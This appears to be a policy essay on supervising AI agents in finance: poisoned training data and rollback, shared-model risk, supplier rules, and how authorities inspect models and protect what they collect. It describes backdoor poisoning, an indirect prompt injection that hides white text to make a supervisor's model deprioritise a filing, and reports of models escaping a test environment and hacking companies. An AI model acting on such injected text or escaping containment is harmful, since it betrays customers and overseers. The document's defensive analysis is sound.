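No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so if fine-tuning data has been poisoned, the bank can in practice treat a version as clean only if it predates the tampering. Suppose the bank retrains the agent every month and keeps the last three versions. If someone began adding false records five months ago, all three are suspect. The bank should keep versions for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, and log who changed the training data and when, so it can work out which version to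 restore.

The ESAs advise firms to ensure that backups "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems". For AI, this means that people who can edit the training data or the live model should not be able to alter the saved copies. They also mention rollback procedures, although these were intended for software patches.

If the developer hosts the model, the bank can roll back only to versions the developer still offers, so the contract should state how long old versions will remain available. Rolling back also brings back weaknesses the developer has since reduced, so the bank may need tighter limits until it can move to a new version.

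A supervisor can pick a date at random and ask the bank to rebuild the agent on separate machines as it was that day. The bank then runs a saved set of test cases and compares the answers with those it recorded at the time. Small differences are normal, because models do not always give the same answer to the same input. The exercise will quickly reveal any missing settings or documents.

The DFSA paper defines the goal as trusted recovery, which means having confidence in identities, data and transaction records as well as getting systems running again. Before the bank reopens the agent to customers, it should review what the agent did during the attack, correct false refunds, and check its records for anything the agent wrote. A false note such as "customer entitled to €50 a month" would keep costing the bank money even after every part of the AI system was clean.

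### Retraining

Sometimes no earlier version is good enough, because all of them are suspect or the bank has changed its products. The bank must then retrain the agent from the developer's model rather than the poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues found that fewer than 100 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so removing most of the false records may achieve very little. If a dishonest supplier added 300 false records and the bank finds 200, the remaining 100 could be enough to recreate the backdoor. Discarding everything from the suspect source is safer, but the bank can do this only if each record is labelled with its source.

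A supervisor can test this by naming one source of training data and asking the bank to retrain the agent without it. The bank then reports how long retraining took and how much worse the new agent performs. Retraining should take days at most for an agent fine-tuned on a few thousand conversations. If the fault is in the underlying model, only its developer can retrain it, and the bank has to rely on its fallback or change suppliers.

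### How one flaw reaches many firms

A bank with good limits and a tested fallback can survive a flaw in its model. But if 50 banks use the same model, an attacker who finds a message that exploits it could use it against all of them at once, which would put the financial system at risk.

Suppose each of 50 banks has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same month is about one in 20 million. If all 50 depend on one model, and there is a 2% chance each month that somebody finds a flaw that makes them all fail, the chance is one in 50. Both cases average one failure a month, so a supervisor who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

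Real banks fall between these extremes because they use different instructions, tools and limits. An attack message that works on the model at every bank may cost one bank €500 and another €500,000. However, a hosted model can change for all its customers on the same day, so a new weakness may reach every bank before any has tested for it.

Firms may not know when their AI systems depend on the same model. The bank might buy its refund agent, document reader and fraud alerts from three different companies that all use the same model. The DFSA paper warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide this kind of dependence. It is likely to be common, because outside suppliers provide AI for 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to a survey reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). However, that figure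 measures dependence on outside suppliers in general, not how many firms depend on the same model.

Central banks now treat the problem as one of financial stability. The Bank of England wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks for the G20, had told firms in August to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or in shared technology, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

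Sensible reactions by individual firms can make such a disruption worse. If 50 banks switch off their agents on the same morning and move to the same backup supplier, that supplier may run out of capacity. Only supervisors see all 50 fallback plans, so they are best placed to notice that the plans depend on the same company.

### What the rules on critical suppliers can do

Under DORA, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, assess whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. A supervisor could ask firms to add the name and version of each underlying model to the register. The law firm TLT similarly advises UK firms to assess how far they rely on other companies' models and to be able to explain that reliance. A bank that finds it depends on one developer cannot tell from its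 own assessment how many other banks depend on the same one.

DORA therefore also lets the ESAs supervise the suppliers that matter most to the sector. The ESAs can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes. In their July statement, they said they had asked these suppliers how they were dealing with the risks from advanced AI. They also said that AI-related threats should be part of their 2027 examinations.

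These powers have gaps. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the big cloud businesses but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. A supplier can also decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using its services. If 50 banks depend on a model, that order could cause much of the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

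The UK has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties and the Bank of England, PRA and FCA jointly oversee them. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle came under oversight on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, joined them in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and for their own contingency plans (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

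Many banks get their models through the large cloud companies, so overseeing those companies covers part of the risk. An examiner can check whether a cloud service separates its customers' data, limits access and recovers from failures. But if another company made the model, the examiner may learn little about how the model responds to a hostile email. The AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable models under the AI Act, but it has no particular duty to protect banks. The financial supervisors and the AI Office would each need information that the other holds.

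Rules for suppliers cannot make a model immune to prompt injection, but supervisors can get the developer to give notice of new versions, introduce them gradually rather than to all banks on one day, keep the previous version available, and warn every customer when an attack succeeds against one of them. If 50 banks use the model, a gradual introduction might let the first five discover a new weakness before it reaches the other 45.

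### What financial supervisors asked for in 2026

Most of what financial supervisors published in 2026 dealt with a different threat, attackers who use AI to break into ordinary computer systems. They had good reason to put it first. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

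The test result shows that a bank can no longer count on having weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its use. It does not show that any OpenAI customer could repeat the attack on a bank, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

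The ESAs' statement of 31 July is almost entirely about attackers who use AI. All 16 example measures in its annex, such as faster patching, continuous scanning and better backups, respond to that threat. Firms' own AI comes up in two places. The ESAs want firms to include AI components in their technology inventories, and they want management's risk limits to cover the firm's use of advanced models. They don't mention prompt injection or data poisoning. The statement adds no requirements to DORA, and firms can apply the measures in proportion to their size and risks.

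New Zealand's supervisors divided their attention more evenly. On 15 October, the central bank and the markets regulator set out expectations on three risks: increased cyber risk, challenges of governance and oversight, and growing dependence on suppliers (RBNZ and FMA, 2026). The first comes from attackers who use AI, while the other two also concern the AI that firms run themselves. Louise Unger of the markets regulator said that boards need to know where their business uses AI and who is accountable for it. A bank that lacks even this information would struggle to contain a hijacked agent. A month later, the central bank warned that faster attacks had left firms less time to fix flaws, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026).

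The UK practices of 19 November are non-binding and separate from the formal consultation on cyber resilience that the three authorities opened at the same time. Financial News describes them as mainly about speed. Attackers may exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months, so firms should monitor their systems continuously and, where feasible, install patches automatically without interrupting service. Firms' own AI appears mostly as a defensive tool. The authorities warn that it can give different results when it repeats the same check, so firms need to validate its findings. They also warn that AI-related cyber risks could threaten financial stability by affecting resources that many firms share.

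The FCA addressed firms' own AI in other publications. In September, it summarised what firms had told it about the controls and processes around a model, without adding rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In October, it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience stress test. The reported plan concerns sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows them, though the test could easily also include a hijacked agent or the loss of a shared model.

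The emphasis on attackers is reasonable because they threaten every bank, even those that use no AI. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Many of the recommended measures also help against attacks on AI. A bank that limits access, keeps protected backups and practises recovery will lose less when somebody hijacks its AI agent.

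Faster patching, which supervisors stressed most, does little to stop a model from following strangers' instructions, because there is no patch to install. A bank could scan its systems every hour and patch them the same day, yet still have an agent that sends customers' balances to anyone who emails a complaint worded to make it do so. Banks also cannot install a new model version as quickly as a server patch, because they have to repeat their adversarial tests first.

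Supervisors could close most of this gap without new law. The ESAs already want AI components in the inventory. A supervisor could also ask what each listed agent can do, whose text it reads, how the bank would switch it off and what would replace it.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of agents?

Banks buy agents that can act without waiting for people. If an employee spends three minutes checking each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily decisions, the bank needs about 12 or 13 full-time employees, compared with 33 if staff did all the work. The bank keeps some of the saving, but customers have to wait again, and the checking is repetitive work at which attention fades. An agent that could not read any text from outsiders would be very hard to hijack, but it would be almost useless for answering complaints.

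Graded controls avoid most of this cost by matching the limit to the possible harm. Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, advises firms to apply stronger controls where AI can take actions or use tools "without real-time human approval". The US bank regulator's framework follows the same logic. For the refund agent, the grades might be:

- The agent answers questions about fees without approval.
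- It pays refunds below €20 without approval, within a daily total.
- An employee approves refunds from €20 to €50.
- The agent cannot change a customer's address or open a new payment route at all.

If four-fifths of claims are below €20, staff check 400 claims a day, which takes 20 hours of work, or two to three employees. The bank keeps more than 90% of the saving in staff time, and the daily total still limits what a fraudster can take.

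This reply only partly answers the objection. Attackers will aim just below any threshold, so fraud will move from €50 claims to €20 claims. Grading each action separately would also miss the gradually slanted advice that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Some tasks, such as blocking a stolen card within seconds, are worth automating only because a person would be too slow. A firm can let an agent block cards alone because the bank can unblock them, but an agent that moves large sums just as fast has no such safeguard.

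In such cases the firm has to choose between the speed and the limit, and it gives up a real benefit. The supervisor's interest is clearest where other people would bear the loss. A bank can reasonably decide to risk €20,000 a day of its own money on faster refunds, but it should not be free to take the same risk with its customers' savings or private data.

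## The security and expertise of the authorities themselves

After inspecting the refund agent, the bank's supervisor holds a record of every attack that worked and every weakness the bank has not yet fixed. A thief who broke into the supervisor's systems could get such a record for every bank it has inspected, rather than the single record they would get by breaking into one bank.

The AI Office is collecting similar material about the most capable models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their security practices in response. The answers could show an attacker which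 defences are new and which gaps prompted them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has also launched a tool for whistleblowers at AI companies. A break-in could expose the people who used it.

### What Articles 70 and 78 require

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to take "appropriate measures to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity". Member states must give them enough money, equipment and staff. The permanent staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, so an authority cannot rely entirely on consultants. Each state must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities' resources are adequate.

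Article 78 also covers the Commission, notified bodies and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities have three further duties:

- They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers.
- They must protect that data with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures.
- They must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

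The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps all these duties. A new paragraph in Article 64 provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office's funding still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

The Act does not define "adequate" for either authorities or providers. A reasonable minimum is that an authority protects a firm's material at least as well as the firm does. An authority that cannot do so should inspect the material at the firm instead of taking it away.

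Requesting less data also reduces what a thief can steal from the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor wants to know whether the refund agent reveals other customers' balances. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, or 730,000 a year. If 1% of conversations contain a leak, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The supervisor therefore has little reason to collect the whole year's conversations, although a much rarer leak would require a bigger sample.

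The duty to delete data can conflict with later inspections, because an inspector needs the old attacks and results to check whether a new version is safer. The supervisor could order the bank to preserve the original customer conversations, then delete its own copies and keep the attacks and results.

Article 78 sets stricter rules for some systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. The technical documentation must stay on those authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or obtain a copy.

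### Three ways to inspect a sensitive model

The AI Act mentions remote access and on-site inspections but does not specify how to examine a model's weights. An authority that needs more than documents has three main options.

| Method | What the authority can learn | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Take a copy | How the model works internally, through private tests with the authority's own tools | Theft of the copy, escape of the model during a test, and results that go out of date |
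| Test on the provider's premises | How the model works internally, what the logs contain, and what staff say about them | The provider watches the tests and controls the machines |
| Test through a restricted interface | How the model answers, plus any logs and settings the provider makes available | The provider connects a different version, or someone steals the authority's access key |

Taking a copy gives the authority the most freedom, but every copy is another opportunity to steal the weights. If ten authorities each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18%. A single theft would expose the whole model, because all the copies are the same.

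A capable model can also be dangerous to the tester. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Fortune. An authority with a small technical team has little reason to expect to contain such models better than their developers did.

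Testing on the provider's premises avoids moving the model's weights. However, the provider can record the inspectors' attacks and train the next version to resist them, which would make that version look safer than it is. Inspectors should therefore hold back some of their best attacks. They also need to check that they are testing the model customers use. They can do this by calculating a hash (a short code that changes if a file changes) of the weights on the test machine and comparing it with the hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers.

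A restricted interface exposes the least, and it is enough for most tests of hostile inputs. To check that the provider has not connected a safer version than the one customers use, the authority can send the same questions from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. The access key needs careful protection, especially if the provider has switched off the model's safeguards for the test, because a thief could then use a powerful model without restrictions. The key should work only from the authority's machines, allow a limited number of queries and expire when the test ends.

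The supervisor of the bank's agent could answer most of its questions with a restricted interface and logs of tool requests. For the most capable models, the AI Office should start with an interface and go to the provider's premises when it needs to examine the weights. A copy makes more sense for a small credit-scoring model. Inspectors can analyse the copy on an isolated computer, but they still need to protect it from fraudsters.

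### When the supervisor's own AI reads the files

Suppose a supervisor receives 60 filings of 400 pages each and uses a language model to summarise them and decide which banks to inspect first. One filing contains a sentence in white text on a white background, saying that independent testers have resolved every weakness in chapter 7 and that the file should have low priority. A human reader would not see the sentence, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with the rest of the filing.

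An instruction hidden in the bank's file makes the supervisor's model give the file low priority, so nobody opens chapter 7, where the bank truthfully reports that its agent leaked balances in 3% of tests. This is an indirect prompt injection attack on the supervisor. The bank could argue that it disclosed the problem. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Act punishes misleading information given in reply to a request, and a hidden instruction would arguably count, but the Office would first have to find it.

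The bank's management may not know the sentence is there. An employee or a consultant could have added it, or it could come from a hostile email that the bank included in an honest incident report. If the supervisor's model can also search other banks' files, such an email might get the model to put those banks' unfixed weaknesses into a link, as in EchoLeak.

The supervisor can reduce the risk in several ways:

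- Let the model read one firm's file at a time, with no access to other files or outside websites.
- Compare the extracted text with what is visible on an image of each page, which reveals most hidden text.
- Let the model add firms to the inspection list but never remove them.
- Put harmless hidden instructions in a test filing and see whether the model follows them.

An authority also has to consider who runs the model. If the AI Office sent one developer's confidential documents to a model hosted by a competitor, it would give that competitor a copy. Running the model on the authority's own machines avoids that problem, but the model can still follow hidden instructions.

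Using AI to write is less risky than using it to read what firms submit, because a reviewer can check every sentence of a draft. The OCC says in its November 2026 framework that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. In the example of the hidden instruction, by contrast, a reviewer who read only the summary would not notice that chapter 7 was missing.

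### How many people the authorities have

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers over advanced models, but the two counts may differ in date or in whom they include. Fortune reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Two months later, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 and reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

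The Office has had trouble competing for specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute had started with £100 million, more than twice the Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two of the Office's staff had moved there that year. The institute has no law to enforce, so it can spend more of its time on testing.

The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). National authorities can also call on the panel for help, though they may have to pay. The experts must be independent of AI providers and keep what they learn confidential. They serve two-year terms, so they can't replace the permanent staff that Article 70 requires.

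On 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) rated the designation of national authorities as clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. All 27 had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. An authority that has been named may still have no one who can test a model.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher count than these figures might suggest, about 74 authorities per country. The total is probably so high because bodies that already check products also check the AI in them. If each authority hired two specialists in attacks on AI, the EU would need 4,000, about 100 times the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Most authorities will therefore have to share experts.

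### The evaluation capacity and the testing platform

The European Commission's action plan of July 2026 includes an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which is meant to support compliance with the AI Act. The plan also includes a separate secure platform for testing how well AI can defend computer systems, which is not meant to support compliance with the Act.

The evaluation capacity, due in 2027, will assess the risks of general-purpose models, including cybersecurity risks, and check whether developers' safeguards work. It will not certify models or enforce the law. The Commission wants it partly because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Developers that sign the Code of Practice have to give the AI Office any reports they have from external evaluations, so the evaluation capacity's findings should reach the Office.

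ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are due to develop the platform by the end of 2026. Participants such as hospitals, power companies and public authorities will bring their own tools and access to models. They will be able to test, for example, whether a model finds flaws in a simulated hospital network. The plan states that the platform is not for evaluating models for compliance with the AI Act.

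The evaluation capacity is needed because, as an open letter described by Uuk points out, the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. But a body that helps developers comply and also informs their supervisor must be willing to report bad results about the companies it works with. It would also hold details of many unpublished weaknesses, so it needs the same protection as the AI Office.

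Neither project would test the bank's refund agent itself, so the financial supervisor would still have to do that.

### One incident, several authorities

Suppose the leak of 3,000 customers' balances in two countries happens two days after the developer replaced the underlying model. Several authorities have a legitimate interest in the incident. If each sends its own questions, the bank's few specialists will spend the first day answering them instead of stopping the leak. It would be better for the authorities to divide the questions among themselves.

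| Question | Who should lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the leak stopped, and can the bank still serve its customers? | Financial supervisor | It receives the earliest mandatory report and knows the bank |
| Who else needs a warning today? | National cyber response team | It can alert other organisations before anyone has settled the cause |
| Did the bank protect personal data properly, and must it tell customers? | Data protection authority where the bank has its main office | It can lead the case for both countries |
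| Did the new model version cause the failure, and are other firms exposed? | AI Office | It supervises the developer |

The financial supervisor should coordinate for the first few days, because the most urgent decisions concern the bank. Its first request should be to save the logs and the model's configuration. Otherwise, the data protection authority might want the bank to delete exposed balances that investigators still need. Once the leak has stopped, each authority can decide on penalties under its own law.

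The authorities should also share one set of evidence. The bank could keep the full logs in a secure place where each authority examines the parts it needs, so that four agencies do not each store 3,000 customers' balances. Similarly, under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents on the high-risk uses in Annex III through the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the firm if necessary. This spares the firm duplicate requests, but it makes the market surveillance authority a more attractive target.

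Legal limits can still hinder cooperation between authorities. When the AI Office exercises its new powers over a developer's own AI system, it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. A data protection authority investigating the same system under privacy law would probably have to request the logs itself. Article 74 provides for joint investigations, but only into high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, which excludes the refund agent.

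A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls for authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent enforcement, but it doesn't specify which authority leads. The authorities should agree on that before an attack, along with who may order a shutdown and how to exchange files securely at night.

### Should one specialist body do it all?

Each country could have one agency supervise the security of all AI systems. The best reason for this is the shortage of experts. Twenty specialists in one place can maintain a collection of current attacks and a secure laboratory, which 74 authorities with one part-time specialist each cannot. One agency would also apply the rules more consistently and might notice sooner that attacks on a bank and a hospital exploit the same model. Consistency matters more as national laws converge, since Schrepel (2026) finds in *One AI Act, twenty-seven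 administrations* that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

Someone who knows how to attack a model may not know what the attack would do. A security specialist may get a triage system to change its ranking, for example, without knowing which change would endanger a patient. A medical regulator knows that, and a financial supervisor knows whether a bank can manage for two days without automatic refunds. Moving these regulators' powers to a new agency would also take time and create new boundaries between authorities, because data protection and banking authorities would keep their own duties.

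Even a single institution has to coordinate its teams. The Commission enforces the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and both now apply to ChatGPT. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two enforcement teams share a risk matrix.

Centralising the files would make break-ins rarer but more damaging. If each of 74 authorities had a 2% chance of a break-in every year, together they would suffer about three every two years, each exposing about one seventy-fourth of the files. A single well-protected agency with a 1% chance would suffer one a century, on average. Centralising would therefore halve the expected loss, but one break-in could expose all the files and show an attacker the weaknesses of every bank and hospital in the country.

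A shared technical team is the better arrangement for most countries. It would employ the specialists, run the secure laboratory and test systems when other authorities ask. Those authorities would keep their legal powers and most of their files. The team would send its results to the authority responsible and delete the firm's data after each test. For the most capable models, a single supervisor makes more sense, because there are few developers, and 27 separate investigations would require far more people and would each need access to the same secrets. The EU has already given that task to the AI Office, but the office's team of about 40 safety specialists is small for it.
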